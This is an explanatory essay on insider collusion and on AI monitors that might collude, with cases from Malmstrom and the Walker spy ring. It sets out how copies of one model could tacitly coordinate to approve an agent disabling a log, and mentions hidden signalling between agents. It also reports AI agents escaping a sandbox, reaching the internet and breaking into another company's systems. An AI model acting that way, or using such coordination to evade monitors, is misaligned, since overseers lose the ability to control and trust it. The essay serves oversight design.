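# Collusion among insiders and the risk of colluding AI monitors

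## How organisations use independent checkers

Independent checking means having one person, the checker, approve, watch or audit another person's work. Banks use it for payments, armies for secret codes, and public bodies for almost anything that involves money. A person working alone can make a mistake or steal, and a checker has some chance of catching it. The checker can also be a machine, and companies that build artificial intelligence now use one AI system to review what another does. Both kinds of checking can fail through collusion, where the checker sees misconduct and knowingly lets it pass.

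### Insiders and their access

The word "insider" has more than one meaning in security writing, and the glossary entry *insider* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two. In the narrow sense, an insider has permission to use a system but uses it in a way that whoever gave the permission did not approve. In the broad sense, an insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's people, buildings, information or equipment, whether or not they misuse it.

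Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, prefer the narrow sense, in which an insider is someone who betrays trust, and add that the definition works equally well for an AI system if "entity" replaces "person". The broad sense is more useful for thinking about checks, because an organisation has to set them up before it knows who will betray it. An insider here is therefore a person or AI system given legitimate access that it could use to do harm, though most insiders in this sense never do.

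Most security is designed to make it hard for outsiders to break in. Locks, passwords and guards let the right people through, and that includes insiders. A clerk who copies a file to sell it does exactly what an honest clerk does when copying it for work. The difference is where the copy goes afterwards, which a lock on the filing cabinet doesn't control. Martin and Mercer add that insiders know the organisation and its security arrangements, and often have authority over other people. They consider insiders most dangerous when a capable outside party, such as a hostile state or a crime group, recruits and directs them.

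Nobody knows exactly how common insider wrongdoing is. *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), a handbook from Carnegie Mellon University, draws on more than 3,000 insider incidents, including fraud, sabotage, espionage and theft of trade secrets. The collection holds only cases that ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, so it leaves out insiders who were never caught. The handbook also cites a 2017 survey run by Carnegie Mellon's software institute, the US Secret Service and a trade magazine. Respondents attributed 20% of electronic crime events to known or suspected insiders, and 30% of respondents thought insiders did more damage than outsiders. Both figures reflect respondents' suspicions and impressions, and the first implies that outsiders caused most of the events.

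### Four kinds of check

The most familiar check is separation of duties, which means splitting a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. For example, one clerk enters a payment and another approves it. If the first clerk invents a supplier and enters a false invoice, the payment still needs the second clerk's approval, and the second clerk cannot enter invoices. To steal money this way, either clerk would need the other to be careless or complicit.

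*Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) rulebook for federal managers, requires different people to authorise a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the money or goods involved. GAO calls this "segregation of duties". Where an office has too few people for this, managers must design another control instead.

Under a two-person rule, two authorised people must be present or act together, unlike the payment clerks, who can work in different rooms on different days. The usual example is a safe with two combination locks, where nobody holds both combinations. After 1985, the US military services introduced a version called two-person integrity for code keys, the secret settings that a machine needs to encrypt and decrypt messages.

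The definition in the US Army's *ATP 6-02.75* (2020), a manual on handling such keys, requires each of the two people to be capable of noticing an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task at hand. The Army also requires "no-lone zones" for access to top secret keys, meaning rooms where two or more cleared people must stay in sight of each other. Where an account lacks three fully trained managers, a commander may appoint people who hold the clearance but have not finished the training. These people serve only as the second person, who therefore sometimes understands the work less well than the first. Commanders may also modify the rules in combat zones.

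In supervision, someone responsible for the work checks it. The supervisor may watch the work being done, but more often reviews the records it leaves behind. The US Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements*, an older set of rules for code material, follows the usual pattern. Staff count the accountable items every day or every shift, and once a month the person responsible for the unit's holdings reviews the inventories to make sure that staff did them correctly. The reviewer sees mostly paperwork, so an inventory that somebody filled in without opening the safe can look much like a real one.

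An outside auditor neither works beside the people being checked nor manages them. The Department of the Navy's *Central Office of Record (COR) Audit Manual* (2017) explains how to audit the accounts that hold code material across the department, on behalf of the central office that keeps the master records. An auditor can compare what is in the safe with what the central register lists. The auditor's distance from the staff is an advantage, but it usually means that problems are found late, since the audit comes after the work.

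GAO sorts all controls by when they act. A preventive control, such as the second lock, acts before the harm. A detective control, such as an audit, finds the harm afterwards, and its value depends on how quickly someone then corrects the problem. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, partly because they tend to be more cost-effective.

### The assumption of independence

All four checks assume that the second person's failure is largely independent of the first's. Suppose a manager plants bad payments as a test and finds that the approving clerk misses one in twenty. If the assumption holds, who entered a payment, and why, makes little difference to whether the clerk catches it, so the clerk also misses about one in twenty of the bad payments that a dishonest colleague enters.

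The word "largely" is there because nobody expects perfect independence. Two people in one office have the same training and the same boss, and they fill in the same confusing forms. If they tend to fail together, the second check adds less than its own record suggests. The Air Force rules for destroying code material illustrate the difficulty. Two people sign the destruction report, one who destroys the material and one who witnesses it, and neither may sign until the job is complete and they have checked the machine and the area around it. The second signature is new evidence only if the witness looked, rather than signing because a colleague already had.

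GAO acknowledges that although separating duties reduces the risk that managers will override the controls, it "cannot absolutely prevent" this, because two or more employees may act together.

### AI models as workers and as checkers

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training rather than from rules written for each case. During training, the developer uses huge amounts of text and other data to adjust a vast set of internal numbers until the program performs well. These numbers are stored in a file that the developer can copy freely. Each running copy is called an instance. Thousands of instances with identical numbers can work at the same time, each with its own task and its own record of the conversation. An agent is a model that has tools and carries out a job of many steps by itself. A coding agent, for example, writes programs, runs them and fixes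 what fails.

An AI monitor is an AI model that reads another model's actions or reasoning and flags misconduct. "Reasoning" here means the working notes that many current models write before answering. The monitor may be a different model or another instance of the same one.

An untrusted model is one that is capable enough to do serious harm and whose loyalty nobody has established. It may still be loyal, just as a new employee whose background check has not come back may well be honest.

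Developers have turned to AI monitors mainly because of the volume of actions to check. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system for Codex, the coding agent made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage, and previously had to ask the user before doing most things outside it. With auto-review switched on, a separate agent approves or denies those requests. The arrangement is the same as that of the two payment clerks, except that both are agents.

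They illustrate it with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the other 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. A person approving actions by hand would have been interrupted 720 times rather than three, which fits the overall figure of roughly 200 times fewer stops. They also argue that the interruptions were themselves a hazard, because annoyed users switched to a mode with no such checks. They claim only that the reviewer catches "many of the actions humans would want stopped".

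On a larger scale, a Google DeepMind prototype reviewed about a million coding tasks, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a Spanish-language comparison of how the three AI laboratories monitor their own agents. Reviewing that many tasks at five minutes each would take one person about forty years of full-time work.

Speed is another reason, because the value of a detective control depends on how promptly people respond to it, as GAO points out. In September 2026 a model that OpenAI was training got onto the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a human responder was reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. OpenAI also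 tested the new monitors on the record of an earlier incident, in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a software platform. In that replay, the monitors raised an alert about half an hour after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay is weaker evidence, since OpenAI already knew what that incident looked like when it expanded the monitoring system.

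The Army also wants the second person to be able to recognise a wrong procedure, and the same ought to hold for machine monitors. A small, limited model is easier to trust because it could do little harm if it tried, but it may not follow what a stronger model is doing and so may miss what is wrong with it. This pushes developers towards capable monitors, whose own loyalty may be as unproven as that of the models they watch. This argument is based on how checking works rather than on measurements, and practice varies. Diario TI reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reviews its internal use with monitors weaker than the models they watch. OpenAI built the monitor it described in March 2026 on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its reasoning models. That monitor read coding agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors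 internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

OpenAI has since built a system with several layers around it. The company describes the system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on October 29, 2026, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises what the layers do. The first layer consists of probes, small classifiers that detect suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms that result. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes have cleared for further checking.

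Next, an AI reviewer checks the agent's conversations, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception or unauthorised action. Internal Codex traffic and the most advanced training runs skip the probes and go straight to this reviewer. If it flags something, an investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events, and can write and run its own code to examine the evidence. A further layer of automated investigation follows. Human responders come last, and most of what they see has been passed on by an AI model.

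Scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply, much like an employee who steals while appearing loyal. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents* notes that OpenAI described its March monitoring programme as an early pillar of a safety case.

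In November 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement under which Apollo Research, an outside assessor, is to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. If another AI model reads that reasoning, detection also requires that model to report what it finds.

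## What counts as collusion, and what only resembles it

A checker who lets misconduct through has not necessarily colluded. Suppose a clerk approves an invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist, and the colleague who entered it pockets the money. The clerk may be an accomplice or may have overlooked something. The loss is the same either way, but the company needs to know which it was to respond effectively, because training in how to spot false invoices would help an honest clerk but only make an accomplice more skilled.

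A checker colludes by knowingly reporting misconduct as acceptable, or staying silent about it, to help the other party or advance a shared aim.

### Recognition, silence and purpose

If collusion didn't require recognizing the wrongdoing, every missed error would count as collusion, and a clerk who overlooks one false invoice in twenty would be an accomplice to whoever submitted it. A harder case is the clerk who suspects something and decides not to open the file. This clerk doesn't strictly know about the theft, but avoiding finding out in order to protect a colleague is much the same as looking and keeping quiet, and it seems right to treat the two alike.

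Silence matters because wishes alone do no damage. A clerk who wants a friend to get away with stealing, but reports the friend anyway, has done the job. Silence also has to include warnings that are buried or late. A warning on page forty of a long report, or one that arrives after the money has left the account, can protect the thief as well as no warning at all.

The condition about purpose is the most disputed, particularly among AI researchers. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Foxabbott and colleagues start from the common view that collusion requires a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a mutual benefit at somebody else's expense, but they keep only the last condition. They argue that the harm occurs whether or not the agents are secretive, and they don't want to assume that an artificial system has intentions. *Agentic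 Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) also says that it may be impossible to ascribe intent, in the traditional sense, to an AI agent.

Dropping intention makes sense for measuring harm in a market, but it makes the definition too broad for checkers. If a lazy clerk approves everything unread, the clerk gets an easier day and a thief gets the money, so the two have jointly benefited at the company's expense, even if the clerk would be horrified to hear of the theft. A test of benefit alone can also miss real collusion, since a clerk who covers for a friend out of loyalty may gain nothing.

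Purpose can mean whatever the checker's behaviour depends on, and need not involve a feeling or a conscious plan. If a clerk stops a false invoice from a stranger but passes an identical one from a friend, the friendship probably explains the difference. The same comparison should work on a machine, because it relies only on behaviour. But it can't distinguish a checker who would cover for anybody from one who can't recognise a false invoice, since both treat friends and strangers alike. Telling them apart would require a separate test of recognition.

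Some definitions also require secrecy. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as agents secretly coordinating in ways that break the designer's rules, for their own benefit and at others' expense. Requiring secrecy adds little in the case of a checker, because a checker who stays silent already hides the misconduct from whoever relies on the check. Bribery doesn't need a separate condition either, because a clerk who takes a colleague's bribe lets the payment through to give the colleague what the bribe was for.

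### Failures that look the same from outside

Shared blind spots are the most innocent of the failures that resemble collusion. Suppose two clerks learned on the same course that invoices from registered suppliers are safe. A thief who registers a fake supplier gets past both of them, and would get past a third clerk from the same course. Their failures are linked, meaning that they happen together more often than they would by chance, but only the thief has done anything wrong.

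Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each member of a group checks less because others are also checking. For example, a clerk might sign after a glance because an auditor will look later, while the auditor looks at only a few payments because a clerk has signed them all. Requiring another signature may lead each person to check even less.

A deceived checker examines the evidence properly, but someone has faked it, such as a thief who forges a letter from the supplier. Deception differs from a blind spot because someone is deliberately causing the error and will adapt when the checks change. Training the checker helps less than calling the supplier on a number that the thief did not provide.

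A coerced checker recognises the misconduct but stays silent out of fear. Without the threat, the checker would probably report it, whereas a willing accomplice would not. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because a manager who controls promotions can make a threat and promise a reward in the same sentence.

Regulatory capture is the hardest case to distinguish from collusion. It occurs when a public agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. The agency's inspectors may have worked in that industry, rely on it for information or hope to return to it. A captured inspector can sincerely believe that a lenient decision is sensible, and so see no misconduct to report. Capture becomes collusion when the inspector knows that a company has broken the rules and ignores the violation for the company's sake.

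| Failure | What the checker knows | What the checker wants | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | That the act is misconduct | To help the worker, or an aim both share | A checker with no stake in the result; pairings that change without notice; rewards for reporting |
| Shared blind spot | Nothing amiss | To do the job | A checker with different training or information |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Little, after hardly looking | To save effort on work that others check too | One named person who answers for each check |
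| Deceived checker | A false version of events | To do the job | Evidence that the worker cannot alter |
| Coerced checker | That the act is misconduct | To escape the threatened harm | A confidential way to report, and protection from reprisals |
| Regulatory capture | The facts, judged by the industry's standards | To be reasonable and keep good relations | Outside review; limits on moving between agency and industry |

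A remedy for one failure can make another worse. Making one named person responsible for a check addresses diffusion of responsibility, but a thief then knows whom to bribe. Real cases also often involve more than one kind of failure. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) takes the measures people use against collusion and proposes counterparts for groups of AI agents. These counterparts will do little for a monitor that failed to interpret its input correctly.

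### Whether collusion needs an agreement

The three conditions don't require the checker and the worker to have agreed on anything. Competition law and economics have long dealt with this question in connection with prices. In explicit collusion, the familiar kind, rival firms communicate and settle on a high price. In tacit collusion, the parties coordinate without exchanging messages, because each expects the other to act the same way. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) explains that economists use the term "tacit collusion" when a small group of sellers coordinates and raises prices or profits without an explicit agreement.

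A standard illustration uses two petrol stations on opposite corners of a remote crossroads. Each owner can read the other's price sign. If one cuts the price, the other will match it within the hour, and both will sell about as much petrol as before at a lower price. Both owners can work this out, so they keep their prices high without needing to speak to each other.

The U.S. Supreme Court described tacit collusion in *Brooke Group* (1993) as "not in itself unlawful". Liggett, a cigarette maker, had claimed that a larger rival sold cheap cigarettes at a loss to pressure Liggett into raising its prices. The court rejected the claim on the evidence. It thought tacit collusion would be very hard to sustain because firms must rely on ambiguous signals that others can misread, especially in a changing market. It also warned that a rise in prices does not by itself show that anyone coordinated.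 Likewise, if two checkers both approve something bad, that does not by itself show that they colluded.

According to Wolters Kluwer's *OECD Workshop Addresses Algorithms and Collusion Issues*, a legal blog's account of a discussion about pricing software, a finding of illegal agreement has traditionally required some proof of direct or indirect contact. Courts also have a practical reason not to punish petrol stations for matching each other's posted prices, since they can hardly order an owner to ignore a rival's sign across the road.

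*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion on the assumption that it is difficult and unstable, and that AI agents break this assumption. The paper also presents the opposing view that demonstrations with AI agents may overstate how durable such collusion would be in a market with many firms or fast-changing conditions. On both views, the difficulty of coordinating depends on the parties and their surroundings, which can change. The legal question matters less to anyone who relies on a check, because a company whose clerk covers for a thief loses the benefit of the clerk's second signature whether or not the two ever discussed it.

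The petrol stations can watch each other's prices day after day and respond, which a pair of checkers may not be able to do. People who act only once, and out of contact, need another way to arrive at the same choice. The economist Thomas Schelling described one, the focal point, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A focal point is an answer that stands out, so each person picks it because they expect the others to pick it.

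Schelling asked an informal sample of people to match the answer of a partner they could not consult. When the choice was heads or tails, 36 said heads and six said tails. Heads is no better than tails, but people tend to say it first, and they know this about each other. He also asked them to imagine meeting somebody in New York City with no time or place arranged. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling's respondents came from New Haven, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central, and he thought this might explain their choice of station. People from elsewhere could well have picked another place, so a focal point works best between people with the same background.

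Two checkers face a coordination problem when each would like to let something pass, but only if the other does too. If approval is the usual outcome, each has an obvious reason to expect the other to approve.

Collusion without visible messages may look tacit but still involve hidden communication. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists steganographic collusion as a separate kind, in which AI agents hide signals in ordinary-looking behaviour, such as their choice of words or the timing of a bid.

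### The missile officers at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency exams. They work in pairs under a two-person rule, so that no officer can launch a missile alone.

Investigators looking into drug use discovered the cheating when they found exam material on officers' phones, Air Force leaders explained at a Defense Department (2014) briefing. Four officers at the centre of the ring had shared answers in text messages and photographs dating back to November 2011. None of the officers needed help to reach the 90% pass mark, but they wanted 100% because commanders sometimes decided promotions on scores alone.

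According to the Air Force's latest count as of March 27, 2014, the inquiry had implicated 100 of roughly 200 launch officers at the base (Harper, 2014, *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*). Investigators had substantiated the allegations against 82, found no credible evidence against nine, and still had nine cases open. The official investigation report gives lower figures, 79 substantiated out of 88, because it covers only the cases that had reached its team.

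*A year later* (Lowther, 2015) reports that sixteen officers had lost pay and received a reprimand, most of the others had received milder administrative action, and four cases were still pending. Lowther, who had served on the investigation team, still used the figure of 79. The Air Force had also removed nine commanders and other leaders, and the head of the missile wing had resigned. By June 2014, about two-thirds of the officers involved were back on duty or retraining for it, according to the Flathead Beacon's *Most Malmstrom Airmen Return to Alert Duty* (2014).

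Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 74 of the 79 officers had sent, received or asked for exam answers, including 28 who had both sent and received them. The other five had known about the cheating but not reported it. The officers were not assigned to supervise each other's exams, but the Air Force expected anyone who knew of misconduct to report it, so each of them was a checker in a weak sense.

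On that basis, the 74 fit the definition fairly well. They knew about the exchange, kept quiet, and shared an interest in continuing it, and their text messages made the collusion explicit. The five are harder to classify. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the missile and bomber forces, said officers believed they were helping somebody, and silence for that reason would be collusion. But some of the five may have been afraid, or may have assumed that one of the many others who knew would come forward, and silence for those reasons would only resemble collusion.

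The commanders may have been deliberately ignorant of the cheating. Investigators concluded that none of them took part or knew about the specific forms it took. But 60.2% of the officers who answered a survey agreed at least to some extent that squadron leaders knew of improper behaviour, according to the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. The survey measured what subordinates believed, and some of them had an obvious interest in spreading the blame.

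A shared custom seems to explain the silence better than the influence of the four officers at the centre, though Wilson thought the cheating would probably never have happened without them. The Associated Press reports that instructors at the training base had led students to expect help on tests once they reached their units, and that three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants. One retired officer thought the lieutenants had probably adopted the standards they found on arrival. Four people with phones can spread answers, but it is hard to see how they could have kept some seventy colleagues quiet for two years unless those colleagues already regarded keeping quiet as normal. Rather like the station in Schelling's example, the custom let a new lieutenant tell what the others expected without anyone proposing a deal.

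The cheating was on written exams, and the Air Force said it never put the safety of the weapons at risk. The case is not evidence that the two-person rule failed at a launch console, and sharing exam answers is very different from covering up a colleague's misuse of a missile. But it is a reason not to treat two crew members as independent, since they trained at the same place and learned the same habits about what to report.

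### Two copies of one model

Two copies of an AI model have far more in common than two lieutenants do. Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's software, and two instances of a single model review its changes. The instances have no contact, and neither sees the other's verdict. The agent switches off a log it has no permission to touch, and both instances approve the change.

The company sees two approvals, which could have come about in several ways. Perhaps neither instance understood that the change would stop the logging. They have the same weights, so they tend to overlook the same things, and this would be a shared blind spot. Or perhaps both understood the change and honestly judged that the company would not mind. That judgment would be a mistake, but neither instance would have recognised any misconduct.

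Now suppose each instance recognises the violation and approves it to help the agent. Each has then colluded with the agent, but not necessarily with the other instance, because each would have approved it even if the other had not existed.

Two reviewers that are copies of the same model collude with each other only if each decides partly because it expects the other to do the same. Suppose each copy aims to protect the agent, but would report it if the other seemed likely to, since a lone approval would look suspicious. Each approves because it reasons that the other, as a copy facing the same evidence, will probably reach the same conclusion. This is tacit collusion without past dealings or a signal, and the copies hardly need a focal point when each can predict the other from its own reasoning. The prediction can still fail, because models usually choose their words partly at random and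 a small difference in instructions might lead one copy to report.

Two federal appeals courts in the United States have recently considered a similar question about hotels. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that competing hotels had not broken antitrust law merely by licensing the same pricing software, even though higher prices followed. In July 2026, the Third Circuit let a case about Atlantic City casino-hotels and the same software go ahead. *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), a comparison of the two rulings by the law firm Arnold & Porter, attributes the different results mainly to the facts alleged. The Atlantic City plaintiffs said that each hotel supplied private data to the software, accepted its recommended price about 90% of the time, and knew that its competitors would not undercut it. The court has not yet decided whether any of these allegations are true.

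The US Justice Department goes further and maintains that a violation needs no direct communication between competitors, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*.

Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the two reviewers would not have an agreement just because they are the same model. The Atlantic City allegations are closer to the case where each copy counts on the other. But the hotels' private data allegedly passed through a common system, while the two copies share only their origin.

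The company could try to find out which version it is dealing with by asking the model, in a setting where nothing depends on the answer, whether switching off the log breaks the rules. If the model says no, it probably has a blind spot or made an honest misjudgement. If it says yes, the company could tell each instance that the second reviewer is a person, and make sure this is true. A model that now reports the change was probably relying on its copy, while one that still approves it may be helping the agent regardless. Neither result would be conclusive, because a model that suspects a test may give whatever answer keeps it out of trouble.

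## The Walker spy ring and the controls it met

The US military's two-person rule for code keys goes back to the John Walker spy case. Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold code keys and other secrets to the Soviet Union from 1967 to 1985, at first alone and later with help from a friend, his brother and his son. Whether the four insiders' cooperation was the kind of collusion that defeats independent checking depends on which checks they faced and who carried them out.

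### How the ring grew

The Navy printed its code keys in advance on lists and cards and sent them to ships and bases. Someone with the right machine and a copy of the list could read the messages. Copying a list left the original in place, so nobody would find it missing.

In October 1967 Walker was a watch officer at the Atlantic Fleet's submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and a struggling bar he owned had left him short of money. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010) describes how he photocopied a document at work, put the copy in his pocket, and drove to the Soviet embassy in Washington the next day to offer his services. The papers he brought included the next month's settings for a code machine called the KL-47. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, already had similar papers from another spy, so its officers could tell these were genuine. *Decade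 of the Spy*, a chapter of an official US counterintelligence history, puts the visit in late 1968, but Walker and two of his KGB handlers gave the earlier date.

From then on Walker left packages at hiding places near Washington, normally twice a year, and picked up cash. In January 1968 he delivered keys for the KW-7, a more modern machine. Later that month North Korea captured an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, with a KW-7 on board, and within two days sent a plane to Moscow, presumably carrying some of the ship's contents.

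Walker's access to secrets depended on where the Navy posted him. A training job in San Diego gave him less access to top secret papers than he had had in Norfolk. A supply ship, the *Niagara Falls*, gave him plenty, but he once had to fly from Vietnam to the United States to deliver the material. In 1970 he served at the same station as Jerry Whitworth, another radio specialist, and began to assess him as a possible partner. *Decade of the Spy* says that Walker asked him to join in 1974, in a San Diego restaurant, and told him that the buyers were criminals. Whitworth learned only later that the buyer was the KGB. He re-enlisted in the autumn of 1974 and was supplying material by the summer of 1975.

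Walker retired from the Navy in July 1976 and became the ring's manager. Whitworth met him two to four times a year and handed over 25 to 50 rolls of film each time. Whitworth retired in October 1983 and earned at least $332,000 in total, counting payments before and after his retirement. Walker's brother Arthur, a retired naval officer with money troubles, took a job at a defence contractor in 1980 and sold his brother two documents about ships for $12,000. Walker's son Michael joined the Navy in December 1982, and his father recruited him the following summer. Michael copied more than 1,500 documents and received $1,000 for them. In 1979 Walker had also tried and failed to recruit his daughter Laura, who was then in the Army.

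The FBI arrested Walker on May 20, 1985. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024), he made about $1 million from spying. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected that summer, told the FBI that Walker's material had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages. Smith (1997), a US Navy captain, thinks in *Ultra and the Walker Case* that many more than a million were exposed. Smith adds that many were probably months old when the Soviets read them, and that the worst damage came from what the Soviet navy learned about American technology and tactics.

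### What each control was for

The Navy had many controls, and Walker encountered most of them. A clearance check is meant to keep untrustworthy people away from secrets. Walker passed his honestly. He got his top secret clearance as a petty officer in submarines, years before he sold anything, so investigators had no spying to find. He also passed the psychological evaluation for people who work near nuclear weapons, and his performance reports were excellent.

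A later check might have done better, but Walker forged papers to show that he had renewed his clearance. Renewals were a weak point across the Defense Department. After the arrests, the Defense Secretary set up the DoD Security Review Commission. Its report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), concluded that someone recruited after getting a clearance was a greater threat than someone who was already a spy when they applied. Yet since 1983 the department had managed only about 27,000 reinvestigations a year, for some 700,000 people with the most sensitive clearances. At that rate, each person would be reinvestigated about once every 26 years.

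Couriers are used so that only trusted people carry secret papers. In Norfolk, Walker had courier status, and he used it to carry documents from headquarters to his room in the officers' quarters, where he photographed them. Someone leaving a headquarters with classified papers would normally have to explain why, but Walker's courier status gave him a ready explanation.

In San Diego, Walker got his material from a classified library and had to carry it past several checkpoints with Marine guards. He had a legitimate reason to be in the building, so the guards could have caught him only by searching him on the way out. The commission found that even in 1985 the department had no overall policy on searching people who entered or left its sites.

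Key accounting was the control most relevant to the theft. Staff signed for each key list, counted the lists and recorded their destruction, so a missing list would have been noticed. Walker photographed the lists and left them in place. He later claimed that he mostly sold old ones, which the Navy guarded much less closely, though few commentators believe his version of what he handed over. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation, he was also a custodian of code material while he was in Norfolk, so he would have been one of the people counting the lists.

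An outside audit only has someone more independent repeat the count. Laura Heath, a US Army major, made this point about the Fleet Broadcasting System, which carried orders to Navy ships at sea. Whitecaps (2005), a blog, says her study was a master's thesis at the Army's Command and General Staff College. *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) reproduces her abstract. She found the system "completely defenseless against one rogue sailor, acting alone", with audits that could not detect illicit copying "even in theory". Too many people had access to the keys, and so many organisations shared responsibility for security that there were gaps between them.

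In comments on an earlier blog post by Schneier (2005), several former operators objected that Heath had misunderstood the equipment. They said the KW-7 handled two-way teletype links, whereas the one-way fleet broadcast used a different machine, the KW-37. One retired cryptologist passed on a colleague's verdict that the thesis was "technically inaccurate". Another former operator accepted the correction but pointed out that Walker had sold KW-37 keys too, so the security argument still holds. That seems right, because the complaint was about which machine did what, and a spy with a camera can copy either kind of key.

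Smith disagrees with Heath more fundamentally in arguing that the existing procedures for handling keys and investigating people would have been adequate if everyone had followed them. In *Command and Control Security*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Unkenholz (1989) similarly blames the administration of personnel security rather than the code machines. Smith and Unkenholz have a good case on clearances, since anyone who had compared Walker's forged renewal with the investigators' own files would presumably have exposed the forgery. But Heath has the stronger argument on keys, because even the most careful count doesn't reveal that someone has photographed them.

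The rules also let one person handle keys alone. Dillon, Fox and colleagues (1992) say so directly in *The Communications Security Material System*, and they consider this how Walker was able to steal the keys. They were four Marine and Army captains writing a student report, so their account of the case is not definitive, but the rules were part of their work.

### Whether the members ever checked one another

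No member of the ring seems to have had the job of checking another. The accounts put Walker and Whitworth at the same station in 1970, four years before Whitworth joined the ring. If Whitworth could have noticed anything then, he was an honest colleague who missed it. When he began stealing, he had volunteered for Diego Garcia, a remote island base in the Indian Ocean, while Walker was at a headquarters in Norfolk. Whitworth later held Walker's former post on the *Niagara Falls*, but Walker had left the ship by the summer of 1974. Arthur worked for a private company, and Michael and Whitworth served on different aircraft carriers.

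So the recruits each stole alone, in different places, and got past much the same controls that Walker had. They did not help him past a checker. It's hard to see how they could have corrupted a second person at the safe when the rules did not require one. In Norfolk, if Walker was the custodian, he was both the worker and the checker, which is a failure to separate duties and requires no collusion.

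The thefts can be explained without an unidentified accomplice. Investigators still took the possibility seriously, and a federal grand jury looked into whether the ring had minor players.

Supervisors were also a check on their subordinates. Walker's thought highly of him, and Whitworth's gave him top ratings. *Decade of the Spy* says that Whitworth became a model sailor after Walker recruited him. The DoD Security Review Commission reported that in virtually every recent espionage case, a commander or supervisor had known about conduct that might have mattered if they had recognised its significance and reported it. Some superiors didn't want to damage a subordinate's reputation or the unit's morale, and others failed to see what the conduct meant. The commission avoided discussing individual prosecutions, so this is little evidence about Walker's own superiors. Protecting a subordinate's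 reputation partly resembles collusion, but a supervisor who conceals someone's drinking or debts has not knowingly covered for a spy.

A check higher up came closer to being compromised. From the early 1970s Rich Haver, an experienced analyst in naval intelligence, noticed that the Soviets knew things they should not have known. Their ships kept turning up at the right place and time to watch American exercises. Haver privately wondered whether the codes were secure but had no proof, and investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable routines. Smith suggests that the National Security Agency (NSA), which was responsible for the codes' security, may have been biased against concluding that its own systems and procedures had failed. He compares it with the German navy in the Second World War. The British were reading the navy's ciphers, and when German commanders grew suspicious,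 the service that investigated was the same one that ran the ciphers.

The checker had a stake in the answer, which helped the spies about as much as collusion would have. It wasn't collusion, because neither service wanted the enemy to read the messages. Smith also thinks the cost of replacing code systems around the world made it more comfortable to believe they were secure. Replacing them wouldn't have helped for long, because Walker and Whitworth worked inside naval communications and could have sold the new keys too.

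### Family, friends and silence

After the embassy visit, Walker, not the KGB, recruited the ring's new members, and he looked for them among people who already trusted him. Arthur owed him money. Michael wanted to be paid and, according to *Decade of the Spy*, to please his father. Whitworth first agreed to something that sounded less serious than spying for Moscow.

Disloyalty spread through personal ties, most of which don't appear in an organisation's personnel files. A rule that relies on two people is therefore weaker when the pair are radio specialists who have served together and stayed friends than when they are strangers with the same clearances and equally spotless records. Personal ties alone were not enough, since Laura was as close to her father as Michael was and did not join. Walker recruited three of the four people he is known to have approached, but that is not a success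 rate, because he chose people he thought would agree, and anyone he sounded out and dropped would be missing from the count.

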